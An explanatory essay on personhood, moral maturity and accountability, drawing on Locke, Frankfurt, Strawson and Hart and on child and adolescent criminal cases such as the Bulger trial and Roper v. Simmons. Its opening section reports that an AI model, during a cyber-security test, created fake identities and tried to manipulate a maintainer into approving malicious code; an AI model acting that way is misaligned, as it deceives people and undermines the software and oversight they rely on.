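# Whether machines can be persons: personhood, moral maturity and accountability

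## Person, maturity and accountability: what the words mean

Personhood is standing as a member of a moral or legal community. Others owe a person something, and can usually demand something in return. Philosophers have mostly tied this standing to capacities such as reason, self-awareness and self-control. Lawyers use the word more broadly, for anything a legal system treats as able to hold rights or bear duties, and have long applied it to companies as well as human beings.

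Whether a machine could be a person has become a more practical question with the arrival of AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that, during a cyber-security test, an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. A human contractor who did this would lose the job and might well be prosecuted. It is much less clear what consequences, if any, the model should face, and asking whether it is a person doesn't help much until we know which meaning of "person" is intended.

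### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks "is it a person?" may want to know whether others can wrong it, whether they can fairly blame it, or what status the law gives it. A being that others can wrong is a *moral patient*, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A being that can act rightly or wrongly, and can deserve blame for acting wrongly, is a *moral agent*. *Moral person* is the broader term for a being with the standing, and usually the capacities, of a full member of the moral community. In law, a *natural person* is a human being whom the law recognises as a person, and a *juristic person* is an entity, typically a company, to which the law has given that status.

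These questions can have different answers for the same entity. Hurting a newborn for fun gravely wrongs the newborn, and the law counts it as a person from birth, but nobody blames it for keeping the house awake. For an ordinary adult the answer to every question is yes, which is perhaps why the questions are so easily mistaken for one. A company is clearly a legal person, since it owns property, makes contracts and sues in its own name. There is a long-running dispute about group agency over whether a company can do wrong, over and above the people who run it. It is even more doubtful that anyone can wrong the company itself, as opposed to its shareholders and staff.

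*Accountability* mainly concerns the question of blame. To be accountable is to be open to justified demands for explanation, blame, repair or punishment for what one did. *Liability* is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without fault. For example, an employer who did nothing wrong may still have to pay for a wall that the firm's driver knocked down.

### The doer and the one who pays

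John Locke's account of persons still shapes this debate. He added it to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. Locke distinguished being the same human animal, which he called the same "man", from being the same person. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself, the same thing at different times and places. To show the difference, he imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the memories of the prince's life with it. Locke argued that everyone else would see the same cobbler, but the person would now be the prince and would be accountable only for what the prince did.

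Locke called "person" a forensic, or legal, term that assigns actions and their merit to whoever owns them. Boeker, in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of John Locke*, treats this claim together with Locke's arguments about sameness of human being and of substance. Owning a past action depends partly on being conscious of it, which most readers have taken to mean remembering it. Someone without that memory is the wrong person to punish. Locke held that punishing the waking Socrates for thoughts that only the sleeping Socrates had would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. Ownership also depends on concern, because a self feels pleasure and pain and cares what happens to it. If no one had that concern, the punishment would not be bad for anyone.

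Memory is an unreliable link, though, and Locke saw part of the problem. A drunkard may remember nothing the next morning. Locke thought human courts were right to punish him anyway, because the prosecution can prove the deed but the defendant cannot prove that he has forgotten it. Only at the Last Judgement would nobody have to answer for what he knew nothing of. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic, found a worse problem. An old general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged as a schoolboy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Later defenders of Locke usually reply that overlapping chains of memory are enough, and accountability over time probably requires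 no more than that.

### What it takes to deserve blame

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a being that follows whichever impulse is strongest is not a person, even if it remembers its past and fears for its future. Many animals have what he called first-order desires, which are desires to do one thing or another. Persons also have desires about their desires. In particular, they form what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, which means they want a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act. He compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and doesn't want to act on it, but he keeps doing so. Frankfurt considered him a person whose will is not free. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", may both want the drug and want to avoid it, but he is not a person because he does not care which desire prevails.

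McDonald points out in the journal *Existenz* that Frankfurt was partly reacting to the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson's definition of a person as an individual with both consciousness and bodily characteristics. Many animals meet that definition. Frankfurt's own definition is awkward too, because it makes children wantons, and an objection in the MIT lecture notes *frankfurt ii* is that an adult without second-order volitions would surely still count as a person. The objection looks obviously right if the question is whether others can wrong her, but Frankfurt has more of a case if the question is whether she can answer for what she does, because someone who never takes sides among her own motives has little to stand behind or disown.

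Strawson later approached responsibility through the feelings of people who are treated badly. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) was a lecture about whether blame would be unjustified if determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, were true. But it mostly describes what it is like to blame someone. If a man treads on your hand, the pain may be the same whether he did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness participant attitudes, and they rest on a demand that other people show us some degree of goodwill.

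People deflect resentment with two kinds of plea. Those who say "He didn't know" or "he was pushed" deny that this injury showed ill will, but still treat the man as a responsible agent. Those who say "He's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" (Strawson's phrases, now dated) go further and invite the injured party to drop the demand for goodwill itself. An injured party who does so takes an *objective* attitude, seeing the other as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. That attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment. Strawson noted that, as a result, one can fight or negotiate with such a person but only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

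Strawson observed that parents cannot hold either attitude to a young child in its pure form, because the child is still growing into someone who can both hold and receive the full range of moral attitudes. So parents compromise between the two, and the compromise keeps shifting. They scold a four-year-old partly as training and partly as a rehearsal for real blame, and at some point, which nobody could date, the blame becomes real. Maturity, in the sense that matters for accountability, is how far along someone is in this process. Intelligence is a poor guide to it, because psychosocial maturity (self-restraint, resistance to pressure and regard for the future) can lag well behind.

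Strawson's text partly answers the objection that this account makes responsibility depend on how other people happen to feel, so that a printer would be responsible because its owner swears at it. He allowed that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of dealing with them, and this does not make those adults any less responsible. When the attitude is more than a convenience, the reason is that the person is in some way incapable of ordinary relationships, for example because he is deluded, does not understand the purposes he acts from, or has no moral sense. So, at least when people are paying attention, their feelings depend on the other person's capacities.

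The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart specified these capacities more exactly by distinguishing four senses of "responsible" in a story about a sea captain who drinks every night and loses his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety (*role-responsibility*). He protests that the storm was responsible for the loss (*causal responsibility*). Doctors find that he was sane and so responsible for his actions (*capacity-responsibility*), and a court finds him criminally responsible (*liability-responsibility*). Only capacity-responsibility depends on what its bearer is like, since a storm can be causally responsible, a contract can assign roles, and a statute can place liability almost anywhere.

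Hart took this kind of responsibility to be the ability to understand what law or morality requires, make decisions in light of that, and act on them. Philosophers now often call this combination *reasons-responsiveness*, meaning the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act on them. John Gardner, in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, read the word "responsibility" even more literally. What he called basic responsibility is the ability to respond by giving an intelligible account of oneself. Hart's captain could have lacked this ability to say why he did what he did, even with his understanding and self-control intact.

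### Legal status in pieces

Courts decide who may own a house without first settling these philosophical questions. In law, personhood works more like a bundle of separate rights and duties than a single quality. The bundle includes such things as owning property, making contracts, suing and standing trial. The legal theorist Visa Kurki developed a view of this kind in 2019. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, adopt a similar one and put more weight on how freely a society can vary what the bundle contains. They borrow the idea of a bundle from work on property, where a villager may have the right to use a field but not to sell it.

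Two of their examples show that an entity can have some parts of personhood without others. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can arrest the vessel and sell it to pay the judgment. The ship has no welfare to protect, and nobody thinks it is conscious or at fault, but it is within reach when its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has had legal personhood since 2017 for quite different reasons. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor that has already done its duty by existing, so almost all the obligations are owed by people to the river, which is protected but answers for very little.

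Leibo and colleagues conclude from such cases that personhood of every kind, moral as well as legal, is a status that a community confers for its own purposes, with no deeper fact that the community could get wrong. This is hard to dispute about ships but much harder to accept about newborns. Slaves could still be wronged in a society that refused to recognise them as persons, and anyone who agrees with that already thinks that one of the three questions has an answer independent of the law.

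A being may have many rights and still be unable to do much with them. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through one's own actions. Newborns and people in non-responsive states are legal persons, but someone else must act for them. Children can hold rights but generally cannot enter contracts or answer for their conduct as adults do. Lawyers think of the fully responsible subject as a competent adult who signs agreements and faces the consequences, and many legal persons do not meet that standard.

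### Five conditions of accountability

Put together, these accounts yield five conditions that a being would have to meet before others could fairly hold it to account in the full sense:

1. *Understanding of norms*, from Hart and from Strawson's remarks on moral sense. A toddler who walks out of a shop with a toy has no idea that it belongs to anyone.
2. *Control of conduct*, from Hart, with Frankfurt's unwilling addict as the hard case. A man whose arm hits his neighbour during a seizure has not assaulted her.
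3. *Identity over time*, from Locke. A court that fines one twin for the other's speeding has fined the wrong person.
4. *Ability to answer with reasons*, from Gardner. A driver can explain that she swerved to miss a cyclist, and others can tell her that the explanation is not good enough.
5. *Something to lose by sanction*, from Locke's idea of concern for oneself. Scrapping a car that ran someone over takes nothing from the car.

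A newborn has something to lose, so others can wrong it, but it completely fails the tests of understanding and answering. An ordinary adult passes all five tests on most days. Several of them are matters of degree, so people must judge at what age or in what condition someone has enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether accountability needs the whole list, largely because they disagree about what blame and punishment are for. Strawson describes "optimists" who justify both by their usefulness in regulating behaviour. On this view, a being that changes course under threat of a penalty has most of what matters, and being able to discuss the penalty isn't essential. Strawson replied that this leaves out something vital. People understand punishment as treating the offender as a member of the moral community who has flouted its demands and may come to accept the penalty as his due. If he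 is right, accountability depends mostly on understanding and answering, and a sanction that only alters behaviour is more like dog training than punishment.

Consciousness is the usual candidate for a sixth condition. Locke would have found the addition odd, since he thought consciousness already underlies both identity and concern. Leibo and colleagues think a community could assign culpability without deciding whether the culprit is conscious. Fourie reports the opposite view from the debate over companies, where Manuel Velasquez argued that only conscious minds literally have intentions and that anything else has them only in an "as-if" sense. If that holds in general, a being without consciousness would never really intend anything, so it would have no conduct of its own to which the five conditions could apply.

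## Two ten-year-olds tried for murder: when a child can tell right from wrong

In November 1993 two eleven-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, stood trial at Preston Crown Court for the murder of James Bulger, who was two. They were ten when they killed him, the youngest age at which anyone can be guilty of a crime in England and Wales. Because they were under fourteen, the prosecution had to prove both that they killed him and that they knew it was wrong.

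At the trial, a psychiatrist and two teachers gave evidence on that point, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *V. v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the case Venables later brought. The psychiatrist, Susan Bailey, testified that Venables was of average intelligence and would have known it was wrong to take a small child from his mother and injure him. The headmistress of the boys' school testified that children know from the age of four or five that they must not hit another child with a weapon, and that these two would have known that what they were doing was wrong. Another teacher agreed. Neither boy gave evidence, and the jury convicted both.

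All this testimony concerned the boys' understanding of norms and did not show that Venables could answer for what he had done. Bailey also reported that he cried inconsolably every time she saw him and could not talk about the events in any useful way.

### Naughty or seriously wrong

The prosecution had to overcome a rule called *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of wrong". In *R v JTB* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, traced the rule's history to a treatise by the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale. Under Hale's rules, a child under seven could not be found guilty of a felony, whatever the evidence. The law presumed that a child between seven and fourteen could not tell good from evil, but if the prosecution proved otherwise, the child could be hanged. The younger the child, the stronger the proof had to be. Parliament raised the lower age limit to eight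 in 1933 and to ten in 1963, but kept the presumption for children between that limit and fourteen.

Judges gradually made the presumption harder to rebut. In 1845, a judge trying a ten-year-old for burning a haystack ruled that the jury could not infer guilty knowledge from the act itself. In 1918, another judge told a jury that it could convict a boy only if he had known his act was "gravely wrong, seriously wrong", which later courts contrasted with mere naughtiness. But a court held in 1984 that a child did not need to see the act as *morally* wrong, only to know that it was serious.

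In 1981 an appeal court quashed the convictions of two boys, aged thirteen and eleven, who had broken into a school, stolen things and made a mess with twelve tubes of duplicating ink. The magistrates had wrongly assumed that these boys understood what ordinary boys of their age understand. In a 1992 case, a court also quashed the conviction of an eleven-year-old who had thrown bricks at a police vehicle and run away, because running away might have shown only that he thought he had been naughty.

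The legal scholar Glanville Williams had argued in 1954 that the rule by then mostly saved children from the probation officer and the approved school, rather than from prison or the gallows. He said it gave the children with the most warped moral standards the most protection from anyone who might correct them. A lower court tried to abolish the presumption in 1994, partly for this reason, but the House of Lords restored it the next year. The Independent's *Children under 14 not capable of crime* (1995) reported that under the ruling the prosecution still needed clear evidence of the child's knowledge, apart from the offence itself.

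Lord Lowry, who gave the leading speech, answered that the rule was meant to convict children who were morally responsible, possibly because of a better upbringing, and to spare those who were not. He admitted that this was not entirely satisfying. It is quite a good answer as an account of blame, because a child who does not know that an act is wrong does not deserve blame for it, whatever the reason for his ignorance. Williams's objection is strong only if the main purpose of a youth court is to reach children who need help or restraint.

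In 1990 the government thought that the presumption made proper allowance for the still-developing understanding of children between ten and thirteen, according to Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates. By 1997 a new government was consulting on whether to abolish the presumption or reverse it, so that the child would have to prove ignorance. Of the 180 people and bodies who responded on the point, 111 favoured abolition, 48 reversal and 21 no change. Parliament abolished the presumption in 1998, and the House of Lords decided in *R v JTB* that this had abolished the defence as well. The prosecution must still prove whatever intention the offence requires, but a ten-year-old can no longer use not knowing that the act was seriously wrong as a defence.

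### "Within whispering distance"

The trial court made allowances for the boys' age. Social workers showed them the courtroom beforehand and sat beside them in the dock. The judge kept to school hours, with a break every hour. But he and the barristers wore wigs and gowns, reporters and spectators filled the room, and hostile crowds were waiting when the boys arrived. Workmen had raised the dock so the boys could see, which also made Venables feel that everyone was looking at him. He later told a psychiatrist, Arnon Bentovim, that he had spent much of the time counting in his head or making shapes with his shoes. Bentovim thought it very doubtful that Venables had understood enough to instruct a lawyer.

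In December 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had not acted inhumanly by treating a ten-year-old as criminally responsible. The judges found no common European standard on the age, and thought ten was low but not disproportionately so. But they found the trial unfair because Venables could not take an effective part in it. The government pointed out that his experienced lawyers sat "within whispering distance". The judges thought it highly unlikely that he would have felt free to consult them in that courtroom, or could have given them useful information even outside it.

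In his dissent at the earlier stage of *V. v. the United Kingdom*, before the European Commission of Human Rights, Loucaides replied that the boy had a barrister and every opportunity to defend himself, and that the barrister never complained to the trial judge about the procedure. He also thought that a child's ability to take part would be much the same in a juvenile court. That last argument could support either side, since it may mean that some children cannot answer a serious charge in any court. The British jury and the Strasbourg judges were looking at different capacities, because a boy can know that he did something terrible and still be unable to explain or contest it.

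### Fifteen cups and one cup

The headmistress spoke from experience when she said that very young children know some acts are wrong. Researchers had been testing claims of this kind since the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published *The Moral Judgment of the Child* in 1932. Piaget told children about a boy who opens a door on his way to dinner, not knowing there is a tray behind it, and breaks fifteen cups. Another boy climbs up to take some jam while his mother is out and breaks one cup. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier. Children who judged by the damage and chose the first boy were about seven on average, while those who judged by the intention and chose the second were about nine. Piaget thought that young children treat rules as fixed commands from adults, and that they learn to think about intentions largely by arguing and cooperating with other children.

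The story of the cups is poor evidence for those ages, which would mean that a ten-year-old had only recently learned to care what people mean to do. It compares a large accident with a small one that happened during some mischief, so a child who cared about both intention and damage could easily choose the fifteen cups. Nelson separated the two in *Factors Influencing Young Children's Use of Motives and Outcomes as Moral Criteria* (1980). She told 60 three- and four-year-olds and 30 children aged six to eight about a boy who throws a ball, either to play with his friend or to hurt him, and the friend either catches it or gets hit. When the story made the motive plain, even the youngest group judged the well-meaning boy less harshly, though they still tended to condemn him if either the motive or the result was bad.

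Young children also make mistakes about what other people know. Killen and colleagues, in *The Accidental Transgressor* (2011), told 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half and seven and a half about a child who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, unaware that someone's cupcake is inside. Children who could not yet grasp that another person might hold a false belief were more likely to think that the child meant harm. They may have cared about intentions but misread this one. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording on children's and adults' moral judgments*, tested 169 people, from four-year-olds to adults. Even the adults seemed to judge mostly by outcome when asked the question used in older experiments, but when it was rephrased, intention counted for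 more than outcome from the age of five or six.

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel studied a distinction closer to the lawyers' contrast between naughty and seriously wrong. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished *conventional* rules, such as calling a teacher by her surname, from *moral* ones, such as not hitting people. The test is whether the act would still be wrong without the rule. Children usually think that using first names would be fine in a school that allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Judith Smetana found a version of this distinction among 44 children aged from two and a half to nearly five in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981).

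Researchers disagree more about where the line falls. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many, especially poorer participants, considered these acts wrong everywhere and not just against local custom. Turiel and his colleagues have replied that people who condemn such acts often believe the acts do cause harm. Both sides accept that small children regard hitting as more than a breach of the rules, so the headmistress's view on that point is well supported. It is less clear that an eleven-year-old would think the same of holding a motorcycle's handlebars while a friend forces the lock, which is roughly what the boy in the 1995 case had done at twelve.

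### Why Heinz should steal the drug

Someone can know that an act is wrong without fully understanding why. Lawrence Kohlberg, who began studying moral reasoning at the University of Chicago in the 1950s, told boys about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A local druggist has a drug that might save her but charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay the rest later. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should break in and steal the drug.

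Kohlberg was interested in the reasons that people gave, and hardly at all in whether they said yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Doing as authorities say and staying out of trouble | He shouldn't, because the police will catch him. |
| 2. Interests and exchange | Getting what one needs, with fair deals for others | He should, because he needs his wife and she might do the same for him. |
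| 3. Good relationships | Being what people close to one expect | He should, because a good husband wouldn't let her die. |
| 4. Social order | Keeping the laws on which everyone relies | He shouldn't, because nobody would be safe if people broke the law whenever they had a good reason. |
| 5. Social contract and rights | Respecting rights and rules that people could freely agree to | He should, because laws exist to protect people, and this one is failing to. |
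| 6. Universal principles | Acting on principles that one would accept in anyone's place | He should, even for a stranger, because anyone would put a life above property if they might be the one dying. |

Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), reported on 58 boys whom they had interviewed every few years for two decades. The boys moved up through the stages in order and rarely slipped back. At ten, most of them reasoned at the first two stages. Only a minority of the men ever reached stage 5, and Kohlberg's group stopped scoring stage 6 because they could not find enough people who reasoned that way. (Other researchers later built a multiple-choice instrument, the Defining Issues Test, on the same scheme.)

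None of Kohlberg's stages of moral development is an obvious threshold for blame. Requiring stage 5 would excuse most adults, while requiring only stage 2 would make most ten-year-olds responsible. A boy who refrains from violence only because he would get into trouble has a limited understanding of why it is wrong, but the English courts had never required more than that he knew it was seriously wrong.

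Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his stages from interviews with boys and then used them to score everyone. She described two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake treated the dilemma almost as a math problem and concluded that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy wanted Heinz to borrow the money or persuade the druggist, and worried about what would happen to his sick wife if he went to prison. Kohlberg's scoring put Amy lower than Jake, but Gilligan saw in her answer an ethic of care that his stages left out.

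Later reviews gave only weak support to the claim about sex. Lawrence Walker's *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning* (1984) found no significant difference between the sexes in most of its samples. Jaffee and Hyde's *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000) combined 113 studies and found that women leaned only slightly towards care, and men only slightly towards justice. Gilligan's criticism seems to hold better without the claim about sex. Amy was thinking hard about what would happen to everyone involved, and it is difficult to see why that is less mature in an eleven-year-old.

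Others doubted that the stages apply outside the West. John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries in *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development* (1985). The lower stages appeared almost everywhere, which supported Kohlberg, but stage 5 was rare and was missing from traditional village societies. Snarey thought this was partly because the scoring failed to recognise principled arguments about collective solidarity, such as those made by members of an Israeli kibbutz.

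### Knowing better and doing it anyway

All these experiments measure what people say about a story, not what they do. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. They found that a child who was honest in one situation was often dishonest in another, and that knowing the right answers about honesty did little to predict who would cheat.

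In *Children's Understanding of Moral Emotions*, Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (1988) asked children how a boy feels after stealing some sweets. Most four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong but expected the thief to feel good because he had the sweets. Most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad.

The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed some 75 studies in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980). Most found that people with more advanced reasoning behaved better, but the link was loose and varied with the kind of behaviour. He later proposed that *moral identity* helps connect judgement to action. Someone may judge an act right without thinking it is up to him to do it. If being honest or kind is central to his sense of himself, he is more likely to feel responsible, and failing to act will then feel like a betrayal of himself. Kohlberg accepted part of this. He and Daniel Candee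 argued in 1984 that people at higher stages act on their judgements more often because they are readier to conclude that the duty is theirs.

The evidence for Blasi's idea is positive but modest. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.22, so moral identity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in behaviour. Psychologists in Blasi's tradition usually think that moral identity takes shape in adolescence, which would leave a ten-year-old with knowledge of right and wrong but little of the self-image that helps people to act on it. That may be a reason to expect less of him, but it is hardly a full excuse, because courts convict adults who know that theft is wrong and do not care.

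### Seven in Cyprus, eighteen in Spain

When the Strasbourg judges compared minimum ages of criminal responsibility in 1999, the age was seven in Cyprus, Ireland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, thirteen in France, fourteen in Germany and Italy, fifteen in Scandinavia, and eighteen in Spain, Belgium and Luxembourg. Children do not mature at such different rates across these countries. Some of the variation is in legal labels, since a country with a high minimum age may still lock up a violent fourteen-year-old under its welfare laws. The label is still important because a conviction expresses blame in a way that a care order does not.

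The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends a minimum age of criminal responsibility of at least fourteen. Scotland passed a law in 2019 raising its minimum from eight to twelve, which took effect in 2021. England and Wales have kept theirs at ten, as The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility* noted when a government white paper revived the debate in May 2026. In *Youth Justice overhaul to keep streets safer*, the Ministry of Justice promised to re-examine what criminal courts are for when the defendant is a child, and to report by August 2027.

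The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called in June 2026 for the age of criminal responsibility to rise from ten to fourteen. LBC's *Minimum age of criminal responsibility 'should be raised from ten to 14'* quotes the Council describing fourteen as a "developmentally informed threshold". But many of the Council's arguments are about results, and would apply even if every ten-year-old fully understood the law. It argues that prosecution makes children more likely to reoffend, and that diverting them from court is cheaper and prevents more crime. Legal Cheek's *Bar Council calls for age of criminal responsibility to be raised* (2026) reports that only 233 children aged ten to twelve entered the justice system for the first time in the year to March 2025, and that only one of them went straight into custody.

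Legislators elsewhere have both raised and lowered the age of criminal responsibility. The Australian Capital Territory raised its age to fourteen in July 2025, with exceptions for very serious crimes, less than a year after the Northern Territory had lowered its age from twelve back to ten. Australian courts still apply *doli incapax*, which the High Court endorsed in 2016. Minnesota raised the minimum age for delinquency proceedings from ten to thirteen in August 2026. A state representative who opposed the change, quoted in EIN Presswire's *New Juvenile Justice Law Leaves Communities with Fewer Answers* (2026), objected mainly that officials would lack options when a twelve-year-old turned violent. Emerson's *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (2026) describes how three unionist parties in Northern Ireland blocked a plan to raise the age from ten. The plan would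 have raised it to fourteen, or to twelve for the most serious offences such as murder, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*.

Sweden's parliament, by contrast, voted by 281 to 66 in August 2026 to lower the age of criminal responsibility from fifteen to fourteen for particularly serious crimes, including murder and aggravated rape, as Tastan Sevinc reported in *Sweden lowers age of criminal responsibility to 14* (2026). The government had wanted thirteen. The Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), which reviews draft laws, advised against that in *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare* (2026), partly because ministers had not let the bodies they consulted assess the plan as a whole. Most of the 126 groups consulted, including the police and the prison service, also opposed it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *14-годишните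 в Швеция вече могат да бъдат съдени за тежки престъпления*. Ministers withdrew the plan in June because it lacked a majority. The new law was due to take effect on 10 September, three days before a general election.

A lower age for the most serious crimes has some basis in psychology, because children learn that killing is wrong long before they could explain what is wrong with handling stolen goods. The Swedish government had a different main reason. Scottish Legal News' *Sweden to reduce minimum age of criminal responsibility to 13* reports that the justice minister spoke of an "acute situation" in which gangs were recruiting young people to commit serious offences. A fourteen-year-old who agrees to shoot someone for a gang almost certainly knows that murder is wrong, but it is much less certain that he can refuse the older men who ask him, because self-control under pressure matures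 later than moral knowledge.

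## Christopher Simmons at seventeen: when judgement is mature enough for full blame

In September 1993 Christopher Simmons, a seventeen-year-old in Missouri, murdered Shirley Crook. He instigated the crime himself. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), he had told two friends, aged fifteen and sixteen, that he wanted to break into a house, tie someone up and throw the victim off a bridge. He assured them they could "get away with it" because they were minors. The sixteen-year-old left before the crime. Simmons and the other boy bound Mrs Crook, drove her to a state park and threw her from a railway bridge into the river, where she drowned. Simmons bragged to friends about the killing. The police arrested him at school, and he confessed in less than two hours.

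Missouri's juvenile courts had no jurisdiction over seventeen-year-olds, so Simmons stood trial as an adult. His lawyers called no witnesses on the question of guilt. At the sentencing stage, they argued that people his age cannot drink or serve on juries because legislatures do not think them responsible enough. The prosecutor replied, "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" and suggested that Simmons's age was a reason to punish him more. The jury recommended the death penalty.

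In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of eighteen. It had decided the opposite in 1989. The majority relied partly on the fact that thirty states by then did not allow such executions. The rest of its argument was about how much blame an adolescent can deserve.

### Less blame, but not none

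Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, described three differences between adolescents and adults. Adolescents are more reckless and more likely to act without thinking. They give in more easily to outside pressure, especially from friends, and are less able to escape bad surroundings, since a minor usually cannot move out. Their characters are less settled, so even a terrible crime is weaker evidence of what they will be like later.

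The first two differences concern control of conduct, which is a matter of degree. An adult who joins in a robbery because his friends wore him down has still done wrong, but most people would blame him less than they would blame the friend who thought of it. The third difference concerns whether the man in prison thirty years later will still have the character that the crime expressed. This is closer to Locke's question about identity over time and has little to do with how much control Simmons had that night, so it is a better argument against an irreversible punishment than against blame.

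Kennedy concluded only that the law reserves the death penalty for the worst offenders, and that someone whose youth substantially reduces his blame is not one of them. Simmons remained guilty of first-degree murder. Missouri's supreme court had already changed his sentence to life without parole, and Kennedy's ruling left that sentence in place.

Simmons did not fit Kennedy's description of adolescents very well. He had planned the crime, and he applied the peer pressure himself. His later lawyers brought in clinical psychologists and argued that he was very impulsive and easily influenced, but the jury that sentenced him had heard none of this. Kennedy also doubted that the threat of execution deters adolescents, because they rarely weigh risks and benefits. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in her dissent that Simmons's remark about getting away with it suggests he had considered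 the risk of punishment.

O'Connor accepted that adolescents are less mature on average. But she thought that some seventeen-year-old murderers are as blameworthy as adults on death row, and that the majority had offered no evidence that such cases are rare. She had agreed with the court's 2002 ruling that barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. She thought age was different because it is only loosely connected with the impairments that reduce blame, while an intellectual disability consists of them. She wanted juries to judge each defendant's maturity.

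Kennedy feared that jurors would let the brutality of a crime outweigh any evidence about the defendant's youth, and Simmons's prosecutor had already argued that his youth counted against him. Kennedy added that even expert psychologists struggle to distinguish passing immaturity from "irreparable corruption", and that psychiatrists may not diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under eighteen. The comparison with psychiatric diagnosis is weaker than it sounds, because psychiatrists do diagnose a related condition, conduct disorder, in younger patients.

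Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent that two other justices joined, accused the majority of choosing studies that suited it. He also thought it absurd that someone must be mature enough to drink or vote sensibly before he can understand that murder is wrong and refrain from it. This is a good point about understanding, since even the ten-year-olds in the Bulger case probably knew that murder is wrong. It is less convincing about self-control, because some people find it harder than others to resist doing what they know is wrong.

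### Responsibility, perspective and temperance

Kennedy drew several times on the work of Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Many earlier researchers had compared how adolescents and adults reason, and had found little difference from about the age of fifteen. Steinberg and Elizabeth Cauffman argued in *Maturity of judgment in adolescence* (1996) that good judgement also depends on three traits that tests of reasoning miss:

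- *Responsibility* is self-reliance and a settled sense of who one is. (It is much narrower than any of Hart's senses of the word.)
- *Perspective* is the ability to see a situation from other people's point of view and to consider its long-term consequences.
- *Temperance* is the ability to restrain an impulse and think before acting.

For example, a boy whose friends want to steal a car needs responsibility to disagree with them and perspective to think about the owner or his own next few years. He needs temperance to do either before he gets into the car.

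In 1996 Steinberg and Cauffman described the evidence as indirect and imperfect. For several of the traits, it suggested that the largest differences were between young and older adolescents, which would help a thirteen-year-old defendant more than Simmons.

Cauffman and Steinberg (2000) then collected their own data for *(Im)maturity of judgment in adolescence*, giving questionnaires about the three traits to more than 1,000 people aged twelve to forty-eight. They also asked what each person would do in imaginary situations involving risky or antisocial behaviour. Young adults chose the socially responsible option more often than adolescents did, with little improvement after nineteen. At every age, people with higher scores on the three traits made more responsible choices. Adolescents of the same age also varied a great deal.

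This is weak evidence that the traits matter. People who describe themselves as self-controlled will probably also say that they would not shoplift, whether or not they actually would. People filling in a questionnaire are also not under pressure from friends to decide.

### Eleven countries and two briefs

A much larger study used behavioural tasks as well as questionnaires. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,200 people aged ten to thirty in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. They recruited roughly equal numbers of males and females, all from cities, and tested each person individually for about two hours.

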